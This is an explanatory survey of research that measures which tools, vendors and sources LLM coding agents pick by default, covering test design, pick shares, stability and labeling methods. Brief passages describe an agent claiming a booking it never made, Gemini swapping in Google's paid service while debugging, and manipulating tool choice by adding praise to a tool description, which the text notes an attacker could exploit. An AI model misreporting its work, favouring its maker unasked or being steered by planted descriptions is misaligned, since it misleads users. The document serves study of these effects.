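# Measuring which tools, vendors and sources LLM agents choose by default, and whether the choices last

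## What a default selection is

A default selection is the tool, vendor or information source that an AI agent picks when neither the user nor the operator has specified one. Such picks are common because people tend to describe what they need without naming a product. Armature's *Which tools do Claude Code, Codex and Cursor choose?* (2026) describes a person with no software background who has built a travel app that loses its data every time it closes. The person asks Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to store the entries so that they are still there next time. The request doesn't mention a database or a company. Claude Code proposes Neon, a company that hosts databases, because it has a free tier, is simple to install and, unlike its competitor Supabase, will not pause an app that gets little use. The user accepts and the agent installs it.

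Armature, which sells growth services to makers of developer tools, staged this exchange as an experiment. In a second run, it made the persona a senior engineer, changed the codebase and used Cursor as the agent. Cursor also picked Neon.

### Agent and harness

An agent is a language model that acts through tools, for example by running code, searching the web or placing an order. The model itself only takes in text and produces text. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) explains that it has no memory between calls and can only express the intent to use a tool, in a structured format. The harness is the software around the model that runs the tool calls, returns the results to the model and determines when the agent stops. It also supplies the system prompt (standing instructions that precede the user's request), the tool list, the permissions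 and any skills (packaged instructions for a kind of task). Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor are all harnesses in this sense. Some engineers use "harness" only for the execution loop and call the prompts and tool descriptions "scaffolding", but the wider sense suits the study of defaults better because either layer can change what the agent chooses.

The main consequence for measurement is that anyone who evaluates "an agent" evaluates the harness and the model together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out. A preference observed in Claude Code may not appear when the same Claude model runs inside another product.

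### From request to choice

*BIASBUSTERS* (Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a study of how models select among equivalent tools, describes four stages of tool use: planning the task, selecting a tool, calling it and writing the response. Bias toward one option can enter well before the selection. In the travel app, the agent decided during planning that a complaint about lost data called for a hosted database. If it had decided to save the entries in a file on the user's own machine, it would not have chosen a vendor at all.

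The candidates then come from up to three places. One is the model's memory of its training data, which probably favours products that many repositories, tutorials and forum answers discuss. Ong ranks this as the biggest influence on coding agents' picks in *How AI Coding Agents Actually Choose Your Stack*. The evidence is weaker than that ranking suggests, since Ong and Vikati acknowledge in *What Claude Code Actually Chooses* (2026) that they cannot tell whether Claude Code picks a tool because it is better or because it appears more often in training data.

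Web search is another source of candidates, and agents differ greatly in how often they use it. Armature recorded searches in 94% of Codex's sessions, two thirds of Cursor's and about 30% of Claude Code's, although Claude Code's rate rose to around 80% in newer product categories. When an agent searches, both its query and the search engine's ranking influence the choice. Nine in ten of Codex's queries used operators that restrict the search to trusted sites or a particular product, so Codex had often narrowed the candidates before it saw any results.

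The harness can also supply a list of tools. The test collections in *Toollery* (2026) range from hundreds of tools to roughly 79,000 capabilities, far more than a prompt can hold, so a retrieval program shortens the list first. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a method in which the program converts the request and each tool's description into vectors that represent their meaning, then keeps only the few tools whose vectors are closest to the request's. This step can prevent a suitable tool from reaching the model if its description is oddly worded.

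Descriptions of the surviving candidates then enter the context, the text that the model reads before it answers. Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs* that the usual protocols show the model only a tool's name, a description and the arguments that the tool accepts. These protocols include the Model Context Protocol (MCP), Anthropic's standard for connecting tools to models. The context includes a tool's speed, price or error rate only if somebody has written it into the description, and nothing constrains what the description claims. Adding a sentence of praise to the description can be enough to change which tool the model chooses.

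Coding agents also read project files such as CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md, skills published by vendors, and documentation formatted for models, according to Ong. This material can make it hard to tell whether a selection is a default. If a developer writes "Use Zustand for state" in a project file, naming a library that keeps track of an app's data, an agent that later picks Zustand is following an instruction, so the pick is not a default. If the developer installed a vendor's skill for some other reason and the skill steers the agent to that vendor, it is less clear that anybody chose the vendor.

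Next the model picks from the candidates, whose order and wording can affect the choice. The harness can also force a particular tool, in which case the pick is not evidence of the model's preferences. Finally the harness carries out the pick, within the limits of its permissions and environment. Codex's cloud environment comes with certain languages and database clients already installed, and Ong expects this to nudge the agent toward them, though he has not isolated the effect. Armature observed that, at this last step, agents told to implement a feature at once, with no chance to ask for approval of an outside service, tended to build everything themselves.

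### What counts as a choice

Researchers have studied default selection for three kinds of object. A callable tool is a function that the agent calls while working, such as a weather service, and the choice appears as a line in the log. A vendor or library becomes part of what the agent builds, so the travel app will keep using Neon after the session ends, and replacing it later takes work. An information source is a website or publisher that the agent reads or cites, and its influence may be visible only in a list of visited pages.

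The web pages an agent chooses to read can affect which vendor it picks. Pinggy's *What AI Coding Agents Pick When You Let Them Choose Your Stack* (2026), a company blog's account of the Armature data, reports that agents regularly chose the email service Postmark over its rival Mailgun when they read on the web that Mailgun's free plan keeps data for one day.

It also matters whether the agent recommended a tool or only mentioned it, because a count of mentions can make a product look like a contender when it is never the main choice. Ong and Vikati separate a primary pick, the one tool a response mainly recommends, from an alternative pick, which the response explicitly offers as a second choice, and from a mere mention. In their data, Redux, a long-established library that does the same job as Zustand, received 23 mentions, two alternative picks and no primary picks. Pinggy reports that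 PayPal came up 139 times in Armature's sessions and was never chosen.

Recommending a tool is also different from installing it. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript, the complete record of a trial, from the outcome, the state of the environment when the trial ends. An agent may write that it has booked a flight even though the airline's database contains no reservation. Similarly, a coding agent can recommend one database but leave the code connected to another, or to none.

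### Why one answer tells little

A language model writes by drawing one token after another, a token being a word or a piece of one. It gives each possible next token *i* a score *z*ᵢ, and the software that serves the model converts the scores into probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

*T* is the temperature, a setting that sharpens the distribution when low and flattens it when high. Suppose that at *T* = 1 the next token begins one vendor's name with probability 0.6 and a rival's with probability 0.4. At *T* = 0.5 the same scores give probabilities of about 0.69 and 0.31. An agent makes many such draws before it names a product, and a small early difference, such as which file it opens first or how it phrases a search, can affect the final choice.

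A default is therefore a distribution of choices, and a single answer is one draw from it. In reinforcement learning this is called a "policy", which Hugging Face defines as the probability of taking each possible action in a given situation. If an agent's choices split 60–40 between two vendors, it would pick the less likely one in four tests out of ten, and three successive runs would all agree only 28% of the time (0.6³ + 0.4³). Anthropic runs several trials of each task because of this variation.

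The basic measure is the pick share, the fraction of recorded choices in a category that go to one option. Ong and Vikati found a primary pick in 125 of 135 responses about databases, and 73 of those picks went to PostgreSQL, a free database program, for a share of 58.4%. No single project in the test had a pick share close to this overall figure. PostgreSQL took 90% of the picks in one web project and 77% in a Python project, while Supabase led with 70% in an app that runs entirely in the browser.

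A tool's share of picks also depends heavily on the design of the test. Pinggy reports that Neon received 66% of database picks in Armature's data, while Amplifying, the firm behind Ong and Vikati's study, counted no Neon picks out of 125. Part of this gap may come from labeling, because Neon sells hosted PostgreSQL and an agent can name either the company or the program. The two tests also used different projects, prompts and sets of agents.

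A share means little until one says what it ought to be compared with, and that comparison distribution is the baseline. Blankenstein and colleagues use equal shares. If *K* tools can all do the job, an unbiased model should pick each with probability 1/*K*, and they measure the departure from this by the total variation distance:

TV = ½ Σᵢ |*P*ᵢ − 1/*K*|

where *P*ᵢ is the observed share of tool *i*. With five tools and shares of 60, 10, 10, 10 and 10%, the distance is 0.4, so 40% of the choices would have to move to make the shares equal. This baseline is reasonable for services that really are interchangeable. For databases that differ in price and features it is much harder to defend, since an uneven split may simply reflect good judgment. Other candidates for the baseline are the picks of other models on the same task and the products' actual use by developers, and each answers a different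 question.

Shares can be unequal because of a position effect, which is a change in an option's chance of being picked that comes only from its place in a list or on a page. Faghih and colleagues gave GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, two functionally identical tools with the same description and arguments. The model correctly used the first in 80.2% of test cases and the second in 13.6%. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, never correctly used the second. In a test that always lists one vendor first, this effect would look like a preference for that vendor. Blankenstein and colleagues therefore ran every query five times and rotated the list so that each tool came first once.

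### Four senses of "stable"

Whether a default lasts depends on what changes between one measurement and the next.

- Across identical runs, nothing changes except the random draws. Prompt, model and starting state are all the same. In Ong and Vikati's test, three such runs gave the same pick in 73% of cases.
- Across rewordings, the need stays the same and the prompt changes, say from "add user authentication" to a request for whatever sign-in system suits the project best. In roughly a quarter of cases a rewording changed the leading tool in the same study.
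- Across sessions, the agent may bring something with it, such as notes that the harness saved earlier or code that a previous session left in the project. Ong and Vikati restored the project to its original state before every prompt, so their figures cannot speak to this sense.
- Across model versions, the model itself changes. In Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses*, a July 2026 repeat of the test with the newer model Claude Fable 5, GitHub Actions kept its lead among services that test and release code automatically, but Zustand lost its category to a rival library, TanStack Query.

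A pick can be stable in one of these senses and unstable in another. For example, an agent might choose PostgreSQL every time for one wording and Supabase every time for a second. The senses are also easy to confuse. Blankenstein and colleagues at first saw unusually large variation between runs of a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, but traced it to the provider silently replacing the model under the same name partway through the experiments.

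### Who has a stake in it

Users are worse off when an agent keeps picking a service that is slower, more expensive or less accurate than an equivalent one, and a user who could not have named a database would find it hard to notice. Suppliers have revenue at stake. Armature cites an April 2026 statement by the hosting company Vercel that coding agents initiated over 30% of its deployments, and The Information's *Why Coding Agents Are Choosing Vercel as Often as Humans Do* describes the rise of such agents as paying off for companies that host software. Suppliers that charge per request earn money each time an agent uses their service, and Blankenstein and colleagues found that selection rates for functionally identical tools differed by up to a factor of ten. The sums they can document so far are modest. They calculate that RapidAPI, a large marketplace of such services, generates at least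 $270,000 a month in developer revenue, and they do not know how much of the traffic comes from agents. Evaluators are also concerned about security, because if superficial wording sways a model, an attacker can write a description that gets it to choose a harmful tool.

### Where the research came from

The oldest research on this concerns multiple-choice exam questions. Blankenstein and colleagues cite 2024 papers by Pezeshkpour and Hruschka and by Zheng and colleagues, which showed that language models' answers change with the order of the options. Wei and colleagues confirmed this the same year and found that the tokens used to label the options also affect the answers.

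A second strand of research, on generated code, began when a researcher asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to debug a program that used Dragonfly, an open-source speech tool. The model rewrote the program to use Google's paid speech recognition service. The researcher's team then tested seven models for such provider preferences across cloud services and open-source libraries, and published the results in *The Invisible Hand* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025).

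Much of the experimental material came from research on tool calling, where early benchmarks tested only whether a model could call a function correctly. In the part of the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard that Faghih and colleagues used, each question came with exactly one tool. They added a second, equivalent tool to each question to measure which one the model preferred. Blankenstein and colleagues similarly took the catalogue of web services from ToolLLM, an earlier project on teaching models to use tools, and grouped services that could do the same job. Both experiments still gave the model a short list of options. In February 2026, Ong and Vikati instead gave open requests, without a list, to a complete coding agent working in a real project folder.

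## Open-ended tests in which no product is named

An open-ended test gives an agent a project and a need, such as storing data or taking payments, and records which product it adds. The agent has to find its own candidates, as Claude Code did for the travel app. The design grew out of research on plain code generation. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (2025) was an early systematic test. It had models write the starting code for new projects, among other tasks, and found a clear preference for Python. Experimenters have much more to control when they test a complete agent working in a real folder.

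### How to build one

Experimenters first choose the categories, which limits what the results can show. Ong and Vikati's February 2026 study covered 20 kinds of developer tool. Their July study, *What Kimi K3 & GLM-5.2 Actually Choose* (2026), used 12 categories that each had at least one serious Chinese rival to the usual Western product. This made a preference for Chinese or Western products easier to detect, but an average over such categories doesn't describe developer tools in general.

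The test then needs repositories (project folders with their version history) that do not already contain the answer. *Precedent or Intent?* (2026) shows that existing code can override even a nearly uniform default, although it concerns coding conventions, not vendors. With no relevant example in the repository, four agents made the same default choices, such as numbering records with integers, in 359 of 360 runs. When all six existing parts of the program did the opposite, the agents followed the repository in 359 of 360 runs.

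Researchers have used different methods to keep the project from suggesting which product to choose. Ong and Vikati used four small new projects that had a framework but few services. Armature collected statistics on languages, services and team sizes from thousands of public repositories, had coding agents write 75 repositories to match, and then removed whole services from them. Schipper (2026), in *Nobody asked for it*, started every run in an empty directory. This rules out any influence from existing code, but much ordinary work happens in existing projects. A repository with a service removed is closer to that work but may keep traces of the service, so Armature rejected sessions in which the remaining code had in effect already determined the provider. Because coding agents wrote Armature's repositories, they may also reflect some of the habits that the test is meant to measure.

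The prompts describe a need without naming a product. Ong and Vikati worded the prompt for each category in five ways, some as questions ("i need a database, what should i use") and some as commands ("add user authentication"). A prompt that names no product can still narrow the choice. In their July study, one prompt asked for a MySQL-compatible database spread over many machines, and another asked for a database that handled transactions and analysis together. Three agents, tested in two languages, picked TiDB in all 48 responses. Few products meet such requirements, so the result probably reflects the requirements more than a default. Schipper deliberately fixed the programming language, telling every agent to use TypeScript, because his first Gemini run had produced Python.

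The experimenter restores the starting state between prompts, since otherwise a database installed for one prompt would influence the next. In February, Ong and Vikati did this with two Git commands that undo changes to tracked files and delete new ones. These commands do not touch files on the project's ignore list, which often covers installed packages, or anything outside the project folder. Schipper found that settings outside the project folder matter. Before he gave each harness a clean home folder that held only its login, Claude Code loaded his Gmail and calendar connectors, and Google's Antigravity loaded his MCP servers. Armature ran each session in a new disposable environment. In their July study, Ong and Vikati also wiped sessions, gave working folders neutral names and removed settings that could have revealed the benchmark. Even so, Amplifying had to collect the Python part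 of its Fable data again after a contamination problem in June.

The experimenter must also decide how to respond when the agent asks a question. Ong and Vikati gave no reply in their February test, so 136 responses ended in a clarifying question with no pick. Schipper always told the agent to choose whatever it thought best and build it. Armature had another model answer as the user, which changed the results.

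### Claude Code's picks in February 2026

Ong and Vikati ran Claude Code with three models (Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6) on four projects: a project-management service built with the web framework Next.js, a data-processing service in Python, an invoicing app that runs in the browser, and a command-line tool. Some categories don't suit every project (a command-line tool doesn't need a payment page, for example), which left 270 combinations of prompt and project. Running each combination three times with each model produced 2,430 responses, of which 2,073 contained a primary pick.

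Some categories had a near-monopoly. GitHub Actions took 152 of 162 picks for automatic testing and release, or 93.8%, and Stripe took 64 of 70 for payments, or 91.4%. The study gives 95% Wilson intervals for such shares. For an observed share *p* among *n* picks, with *z* = 1.96, the interval is

[ *p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

This gives 89.0–96.6% for GitHub Actions and 82.5–96.0% for Stripe. The formula is useful for extreme shares, where the simpler textbook interval fails. When Stripe later received all 21 payment picks in the Fable test, the textbook interval would have had zero width, while Wilson's has a lower bound of about 85%.

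The intervals are probably too narrow because the formula treats Stripe's 70 picks as independent draws, when they come from only ten combinations of prompt and project, each repeated up to nine times. More repeats would narrow the interval without adding information about other prompts or projects. Ong and Vikati acknowledge this clustering in their July study and treat its significance tests as descriptive.

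The shares don't show how often the agent recommended a tool as an alternative. GitLab CI and CircleCI, two rivals of GitHub Actions, were never the first choice, but each was an explicit second choice 14 times. The hosting company Netlify received 67 alternative picks and no primary ones, which suggests that the agent considers it but prefers other vendors. Amazon's AWS Amplify was mentioned 24 times but never recommended, even as an alternative, so it is less clear that the agent seriously considered it.

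The largest problem with the overall shares is that they mix programming languages. The pooled share of a tool is a weighted average,

*s* = Σᵣ *w*ᵣ *s*ᵣ

where *s*ᵣ is its share in project *r* and *w*ᵣ is the fraction of picks that come from that project. The experimenter sets the weights by choosing the projects. Pytest, a testing library for Python, took every testing pick in the Python project and has a pooled share of 25.7%. That number is simply the proportion of testing picks that came from the Python project, 44 of 171.

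| Category | Leader, all projects pooled (95% interval) | Next.js service | Python service | Browser app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment | Vercel 77% (68–84%) | Vercel 100% | Railway 82% | Vercel 100% |
| Testing | Vitest 59% (52–66%) | Vitest 61% | pytest 100% | Vitest 80% |
| Email | Resend 63% (53–72%) | Resend 88% | own code 43% | Resend 59% |
| Authentication | own code 48% (39–57%) | NextAuth.js 91% | own code 100% | own code 44% |
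| File storage | AWS S3 33% (25–41%) | Vercel Blob 48% | local files 65% | AWS S3 38% |

Deployment, meaning where the finished program runs, is the clearest case. Every JavaScript project got Vercel and the Python project usually got Railway, so Vercel's overall share of 77% doesn't give the chance that a particular user would get it. Pooling can also make models look more different than they are. The three models disagreed on the leading tool in five categories, but in three of those they agreed once Ong and Vikati compared them within each language.

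### Personas and a simulated user

Armature varied the person asking as well as the project. Its 1,163 prompt variants came from four personas. A "vibe coder" describes symptoms and rarely knows the name of the product category, while a junior engineer usually names it. A senior engineer adds requirements and things to avoid, and an engineer at a large company adds compliance and procurement rules. Between 20 and 25% of the cases also mentioned a factor such as cost or expected usage.

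The personas make the test more realistic but also change what it measures. When the persona is the vibe coder, the agent must decide what kind of product the problem calls for before choosing one. The company engineer's constraints may exclude most candidates, so the agent's pick is less of a default. A single share of picks across all four personas averages these situations in proportions that Armature chose.

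Armature used Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash as the simulated user. The agent first examined the code and recommended a solution. The simulated user then accepted the top recommendation, or told the agent to choose the best one, and the agent implemented it. Armature added this step because agents tended to build everything themselves when they could not ask for permission to use an outside service. The simulated user also reduced the dominance of market leaders and the cloud platforms' own products. In file storage, the agent began to choose Cloudflare R2 in sessions where it had previously always used Amazon S3.

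The chance to ask for permission would better explain the drop in home-made solutions than the move from S3 to R2, since S3 and R2 are both outside services. The recommendation step may itself matter, because it makes the agent compare products before it writes any code. Another explanation, from Pinggy, is that R2 gained when the simulated user objected to the cost, but this is hard to reconcile with Armature's description of a user who always goes along with the agent. If the user did object, some of R2's picks were responses to a stated preference.

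Armature published 5,292 of its 16,893 sessions. According to Pinggy's summary of them, Stripe received nine in ten payment picks and Amazon S3 received 45% of storage picks. Resend led for email with 35.6%, followed by Postmark with 27.4%, but SendGrid led in Python projects and a Microsoft Azure service led in Java projects. Choices therefore varied with programming language in this much larger set too, as Ong and Vikati had found in four projects. The leading products were less consistent across the tests. For deploying Python projects, Armature's agents favoured Render, whereas Claude Code had favoured Railway in February.

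Claude Code, Codex and Cursor all picked the same tool in only 42% of the combinations of conditions in which Armature compared them. For voice agents, Claude Code picked Twilio, Codex picked OpenAI's Realtime API and Cursor picked Vapi. Different research habits may explain part of the disagreement. Codex searched the web far more often than Claude Code, but when Claude Code did search, it read three times as many pages as Codex.

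Chance may explain another part of the disagreement. If each cell compares one session per agent, three identical agents would all agree only about 42% of the time wherever one product had a 75% chance of being picked (0.75³ ≈ 0.42). Claude Code's repeated runs in February agreed more often than that, which suggests that the three agents have different defaults, but the two tests used different tasks. Settling the question would require knowing how often each agent picks the same product when a task in Armature's cells is repeated.

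### Building instead of buying

An open-ended test lets the agent choose no product. In February, Claude Code wrote its own solution in 252 of 2,073 picks (12%), across 12 categories. It did so in 55 of 80 picks for feature flags, which turn a new function on for some users, and in 52 of 109 for authentication. In the Python project, it always wrote its own authentication code. A manual check of 50 cases counted as self-written solutions confirmed about 80% of them.

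Named tools took 88% of the picks, so the February report's summary, "agents build, not buy", overstates the result. Ong and Vikati point out that custom code was the most common label largely because it could collect picks in 12 categories, while a product like GitHub Actions competed in one. When Amplifying looked back at custom code's 12% share in July, it described "a model that buys", in contrast to Claude Fable 5, which built its own solution in 163 of 761 picks (21.4%).

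The rate at which agents build their own solution also depends on the categories and the counting rule. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 13.7% of its February picks. In March, *What Codex Actually Chooses (vs Claude Code)* (Ong, 2026) reported 33% for the same model in a slightly newer version of Claude Code. The March test had 12 mostly different categories, including access permissions, where the agent wrote its own code 81% of the time. Ong also counted a response as custom whenever the agent wrote actual code, whatever tools the text mentioned. Comparisons between agents vary too. Ong found similar rates for Claude Code and Codex, 33% and 28%, while Armature's data, according to Pinggy, show Claude Code building almost twice as often as Codex and Cursor, 19% against roughly 10%.

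Whether the prompt asks for a feature or a service also makes a large difference. Fable wrote its own feature flags in 32 of 45 answers and picked the analytics company PostHog in 12. Nine of those 12 came from one wording, which asked what feature flag service to use and led Fable to pick PostHog every time. In the other 36 answers, Fable wrote its own code 32 times. The 71% build rate therefore depends partly on how many wordings mentioned a service, and PostHog's lead over its rivals comes mostly from one wording.

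In 53 of its 163 custom builds, Fable named a vendor that could replace the code later, either in the code itself or in the accompanying summary. It named Redis for all 16 of its custom caches, which keep recent results in memory to save time. In one sign-in task, Fable explained that Supabase required an account and keys that only the user could create, so it wrote a version that could be switched to Supabase by changing a single file. No user was present to open an account. Together with Armature's experience, this suggests that tests without a user overstate how often agents would write custom code when a user is there to approve a service and sign up for it.

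### Changing the agent or the language

Ong's March comparison ran Claude Code with Opus 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.3 on the same 60 prompts in the same five projects, three times each, which produced 1,452 picks. The two agents had the same most common pick in 7 of 12 categories. In six of those it was custom code, and in the seventh, log collection, it was Grafana.

Whether the agents shared a category winner again doesn't show whether they agreed within a project. For scheduled tasks, the overall leaders differed, but both agents most often chose Vercel Cron in the Next.js project, Codex in 80% of cases and Claude Code in 93%. For logs, the overall leader was the same, but in the Next.js project Codex most often chose Datadog and Claude Code chose Axiom. The 7 in 12 figure is also hard to compare with Armature's 42%, because it counts agreement between two agents on whole categories, while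 Armature's covers three agents on much narrower comparisons.

In the July study, three agents answered the same 60 questions in English and in Chinese. The agents were Claude Sonnet 5 in Claude Code and two Chinese models, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, each in its maker's own harness. In English, vendors that mainly serve mainland China received 0.7% of Claude's picks, 0.9% of Kimi's and 1.8% of GLM's. In Chinese, those shares rose to 19.8%, 25.8% and 30.5%. All requests came from American internet addresses, so language was the main clue to the user's location.

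Ong and Vikati's category results suggest that the agents were mostly inferring something about the user. The Chinese vendors' share was highest for text messages and push notifications, at 54–56% for all three agents, and Google's notification service does not reach Android phones in China. Their share was zero for search software. Many Chinese answers also kept the Western product and added a domestic one for the local market. These additions show that a prompt can contain information about which products would suit the user without naming any.

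Some of the change is ordinary variation between runs. Claude's top pick differed between the English and Chinese versions in 30.4% of pairs, but it also differed in about 21% of cases when the same prompt ran twice. For GLM the figures were 60.9% and about 35%. Each agent gave 10 to 30 responses per language in a single category, so results at that level have a margin of error of 20 to 30 percentage points either way.

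Newer tests ask for whole applications. Preseason, a benchmark announced on the forum Hacker News (widenrun, 2026, *Show HN*), tracks agents' picks over a fixed panel of prompts written for levels from beginner to expert. One prompt asks for a complete customer-support platform with hosting, storage, search and monitoring. Keeping the prompts fixed makes results from different dates comparable. However, the picks within one answer are no longer independent, because an agent that chooses a host may then choose the database that works best with it.

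In October 2026, Amplifying gave the same app request to OpenAI's agent Dots and Meta's agent Muse. Dots published its app through OpenAI's ChatGPT Sites, while Muse built local servers and tried to make them reachable from outside. Each agent came with its own means of publishing an app, so the choice may depend more on the surrounding product than on what the model would recommend.

### What a large share can mean

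An open-ended test doesn't supply a list of options, so we don't know how many the agent had, and the equal-shares baseline requires that number, *K*. Alternatives and mentions give a partial list, limited to what the agent wrote down. In February, Express, a long-established JavaScript web framework, was neither a primary pick nor an alternative. The agent may have rejected it without saying so or never considered it.

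It can even be unclear which tool in an answer counts as the choice. In the Fable data, Neon appeared in a third of database answers, always as a place to run PostgreSQL and never as the pick itself. Among monitoring tools, by contrast, Armature rejected sessions that chose OpenTelemetry, a free standard for collecting performance data, without a platform to send the data to. This makes it more likely that labeling accounts for much of the gap between the two firms' figures for Neon.

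A tool can win a large share of picks because of its quality, the agent's familiarity with it, or its fit with the project. Fit is the easiest to detect, because it changes when the project does. In the Fable test, the leading pick differed between projects in 13 of 20 categories. Some of these differences are circular, as when an agent recommends FastAPI for a project already built on FastAPI. Others look like sound engineering. For email, Fable usually chose Resend in the Next.js project and wrote its own code in the Python one. According to Amplifying, a Python server can send its own mail, but the short-lived functions that would run the Next.js app cannot hold the necessary connection open.

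It is much harder to tell whether models pick a tool for its quality or its familiarity. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (2026) cites work by Gu and colleagues, who argue that models use widely adopted libraries and overlook less popular ones that would do the same job. Ong and Vikati's data do not fit a simple preference for established products. The testing library Vitest was the primary pick 101 times, against 7 for the older Jest, and Resend was the primary pick 64 times, against 7 for the older SendGrid. However, recent tutorials and code in the training data may favour the newer tools.

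Schipper's analysis separates habits that all models share from those of a particular model. He gave 23 models three small TypeScript tasks in five harnesses, 266 runs in all, and read choices such as the framework, storage and test library from the source code. For each kind of choice, he compared how often two runs of the same model agreed with how often runs of different models agreed. The two rates should be equal if models merely follow common practice, but the first should be higher if a model has its own habits. Each family of models had a recognisable set of tools. Some habits were also shared across models. In 69 of 83 runs of a task to build a bookmark service, the agents added creation-date fields that the prompt had not requested.

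This comparison does not show whether a shared default is a good choice. All the models may pick Stripe because it is the best payment service for most small projects, or because they were trained on the same tutorials. Varying the project, the wording and the agent does not separate a product's quality from its fame. An experimenter would have to change one of these two while holding the other fixed, for example by putting a well-known name on an inferior service.

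The two companies behind the largest of these tests gain commercially if vendors believe that agents' defaults decide which products succeed. Armature sells help with getting picked by agents, and Amplifying sells private benchmarks to tool vendors. Both disclose this interest. Amplifying publishes the prompts and raw responses of its February study, and Armature publishes the full records of the sessions it kept, so others can recount the picks.

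## Recording the choice and comparing it with real use

A pick share is a count of labels such as "payments: Stripe". To assign a label, the experimenter has to reduce the record of a session, which can run to many pages of conversation, commands and code. Some studies have a language model read the agent's final answer. Others have a model read the conversation and the code changes, or search the code for keywords that identify a provider. The same session can get a different label under each method.

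### A model that reads the answer

In their February study, Ong and Vikati had a separate Claude Code subagent (a fresh instance of the agent) read each response and name the main recommendation. Unlike a simple word search, a model can tell a recommendation from a dismissive remark about a rival.

It is difficult to decide which recommendation is the main one. In Ong and Vikati's example of the method, the response to a request for a database is to use PostgreSQL with Drizzle, a library that JavaScript code uses to communicate with a database. The subagent records Drizzle. A reader interested in databases would have recorded PostgreSQL, and either label is defensible.

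The agent's reply can also leave out what it did. Lulla and Zhang (2026), in *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions*, point out that an agent asked for a login system may install a password library such as passlib without mentioning it. An extractor that reads only the reply would miss the library.

Ong and Vikati also acknowledge that Claude Code was labeling its own output. This matters little when a response names one product, but if the response is ambiguous, the subagent may record the product it would have chosen itself, which would make the default look stronger than it is. Labeling the same responses with another company's model would show how often this happens.

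Their hand check of labels for self-written code covered only 50 cases and confirmed roughly 80% of them. If that means 40 cases, the 95% Wilson interval is 67% to 89%, or roughly 170 to 225 correct labels out of 252. The check can find named products that the subagent mislabeled as custom code, but not custom code that the subagent recorded under a product's name.

### A judge that also reads the code

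Armature used Gemini 3.7 Flash as the judge, the same model that played the user. The judge read the conversation and the diffs (the lines of code that the agent added or removed), listed every product that came up and named the winner. The diffs let it detect a library that the agent never mentioned, or a recommendation that the agent did not carry out.

The judge also decided which sessions were valid, so its errors can affect which sessions are counted as well as which choice is recorded for each. Armature published 5,292 sessions, which are 31% of the total and cover 51 of its 75 codebases. The company describes them as valid and ready for publication, and says it may release others later. The 11,601 unpublished sessions therefore include both rejected sessions and others that may be usable.

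It is reasonable to reject sessions in which the existing code had already determined the provider, because they don't show the agent's default. The requirement that the agent choose a complete solution is more debatable, because it excluded monitoring sessions that ended with OpenTelemetry alone. In some of those sessions, the agent may have decided that a free standard was enough for a small project. Excluding these sessions raises the commercial platforms' shares.

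Using one model as both user and judge also risks repeating errors. If the simulated user approves a passing suggestion because it mistakes it for the agent's top recommendation, the judge may make the same mistake. People could estimate both kinds of error by labeling a random sample of sessions that includes rejected ones.

### Keyword rules

Keyword rules look for libraries, service addresses and other names that identify a provider, and ignore the conversation. They take little compute to run on tens of thousands of files, give the same label every time and, unlike an LLM judge, have no preference among providers. Catal and colleagues used them in *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* for VIBench, a benchmark in which models write code for tasks that several cloud providers can serve. They based the rules on the providers' documentation and used Claude Opus 4.6 to look for likely errors.

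Two of the researchers then labeled a random 400 of the 60,845 outputs by hand. They agreed on 373, or 93.25%. Some agreement would occur by chance, so they also report Cohen's kappa:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected from chance. Their kappa of 0.91 implies a chance agreement of about 25%, and means that the two readers achieved 91% of the possible improvement over chance.

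This figure shows that people can label the code consistently, but it does not measure the accuracy of the rules. After settling the 27 disagreements, the researchers used the agreed labels to refine the rules, which then matched 398 of the 400 labels (kappa 0.99). Because they had adjusted the rules to these same outputs, this match probably overstates the rules' accuracy on new code. Testing them on a fresh sample would give a fairer estimate.

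Catal and colleagues give each provider 1/*k* of the credit when code refers to *k* providers. A file that imports both Amazon's general library, boto3, and Google's messaging library counts as half a choice for each company. Ong and Vikati instead allowed several full picks per response in three categories. In one of these, deployment, 112 responses produced 86 picks for Vercel and 32 for Railway, so at least six responses must have named both. If exactly six did, splitting the credit would lower Vercel's share from 77% to 74% and Railway's from 29% to 26%, and the shares would add up to 100%. But equal splitting gives a provider that does nearly all the work no more credit than one that the code uses once.

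Keyword rules fail when the code does not reveal the vendor. Cloudflare R2 accepts the same commands as Amazon S3, so programs often reach it through boto3, and a rule that treats boto3 as evidence of Amazon would record the wrong company. Code that connects to Neon through an ordinary PostgreSQL library may not contain Neon's name. Catal and colleagues could not reliably identify a provider in 3.01% of the outputs from direct prompts and 7.15% of the files that agents wrote, and they count these as no choice.

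### The same code under different rules

How a study defines a choice can matter as much as how it records one. Lulla and Zhang have registered a plan for an experiment on when Claude Code and Codex write a function themselves and when they "buy" it. They define buying as importing a third-party library at a point where the program needs that function. Ong and Vikati counted all the login systems in their Python project as self-written because the agent used no authentication service. Those systems typically relied on passlib and another outside library, so they would count as "buy" under Lulla and Zhang's definition.

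Lulla and Zhang also plan to keep only decision points where their rules can classify both agents' trial outputs without human help. This should make the labels more reliable, but it excludes the mixed solutions that are hardest to classify, and agents may behave differently where such solutions are common.

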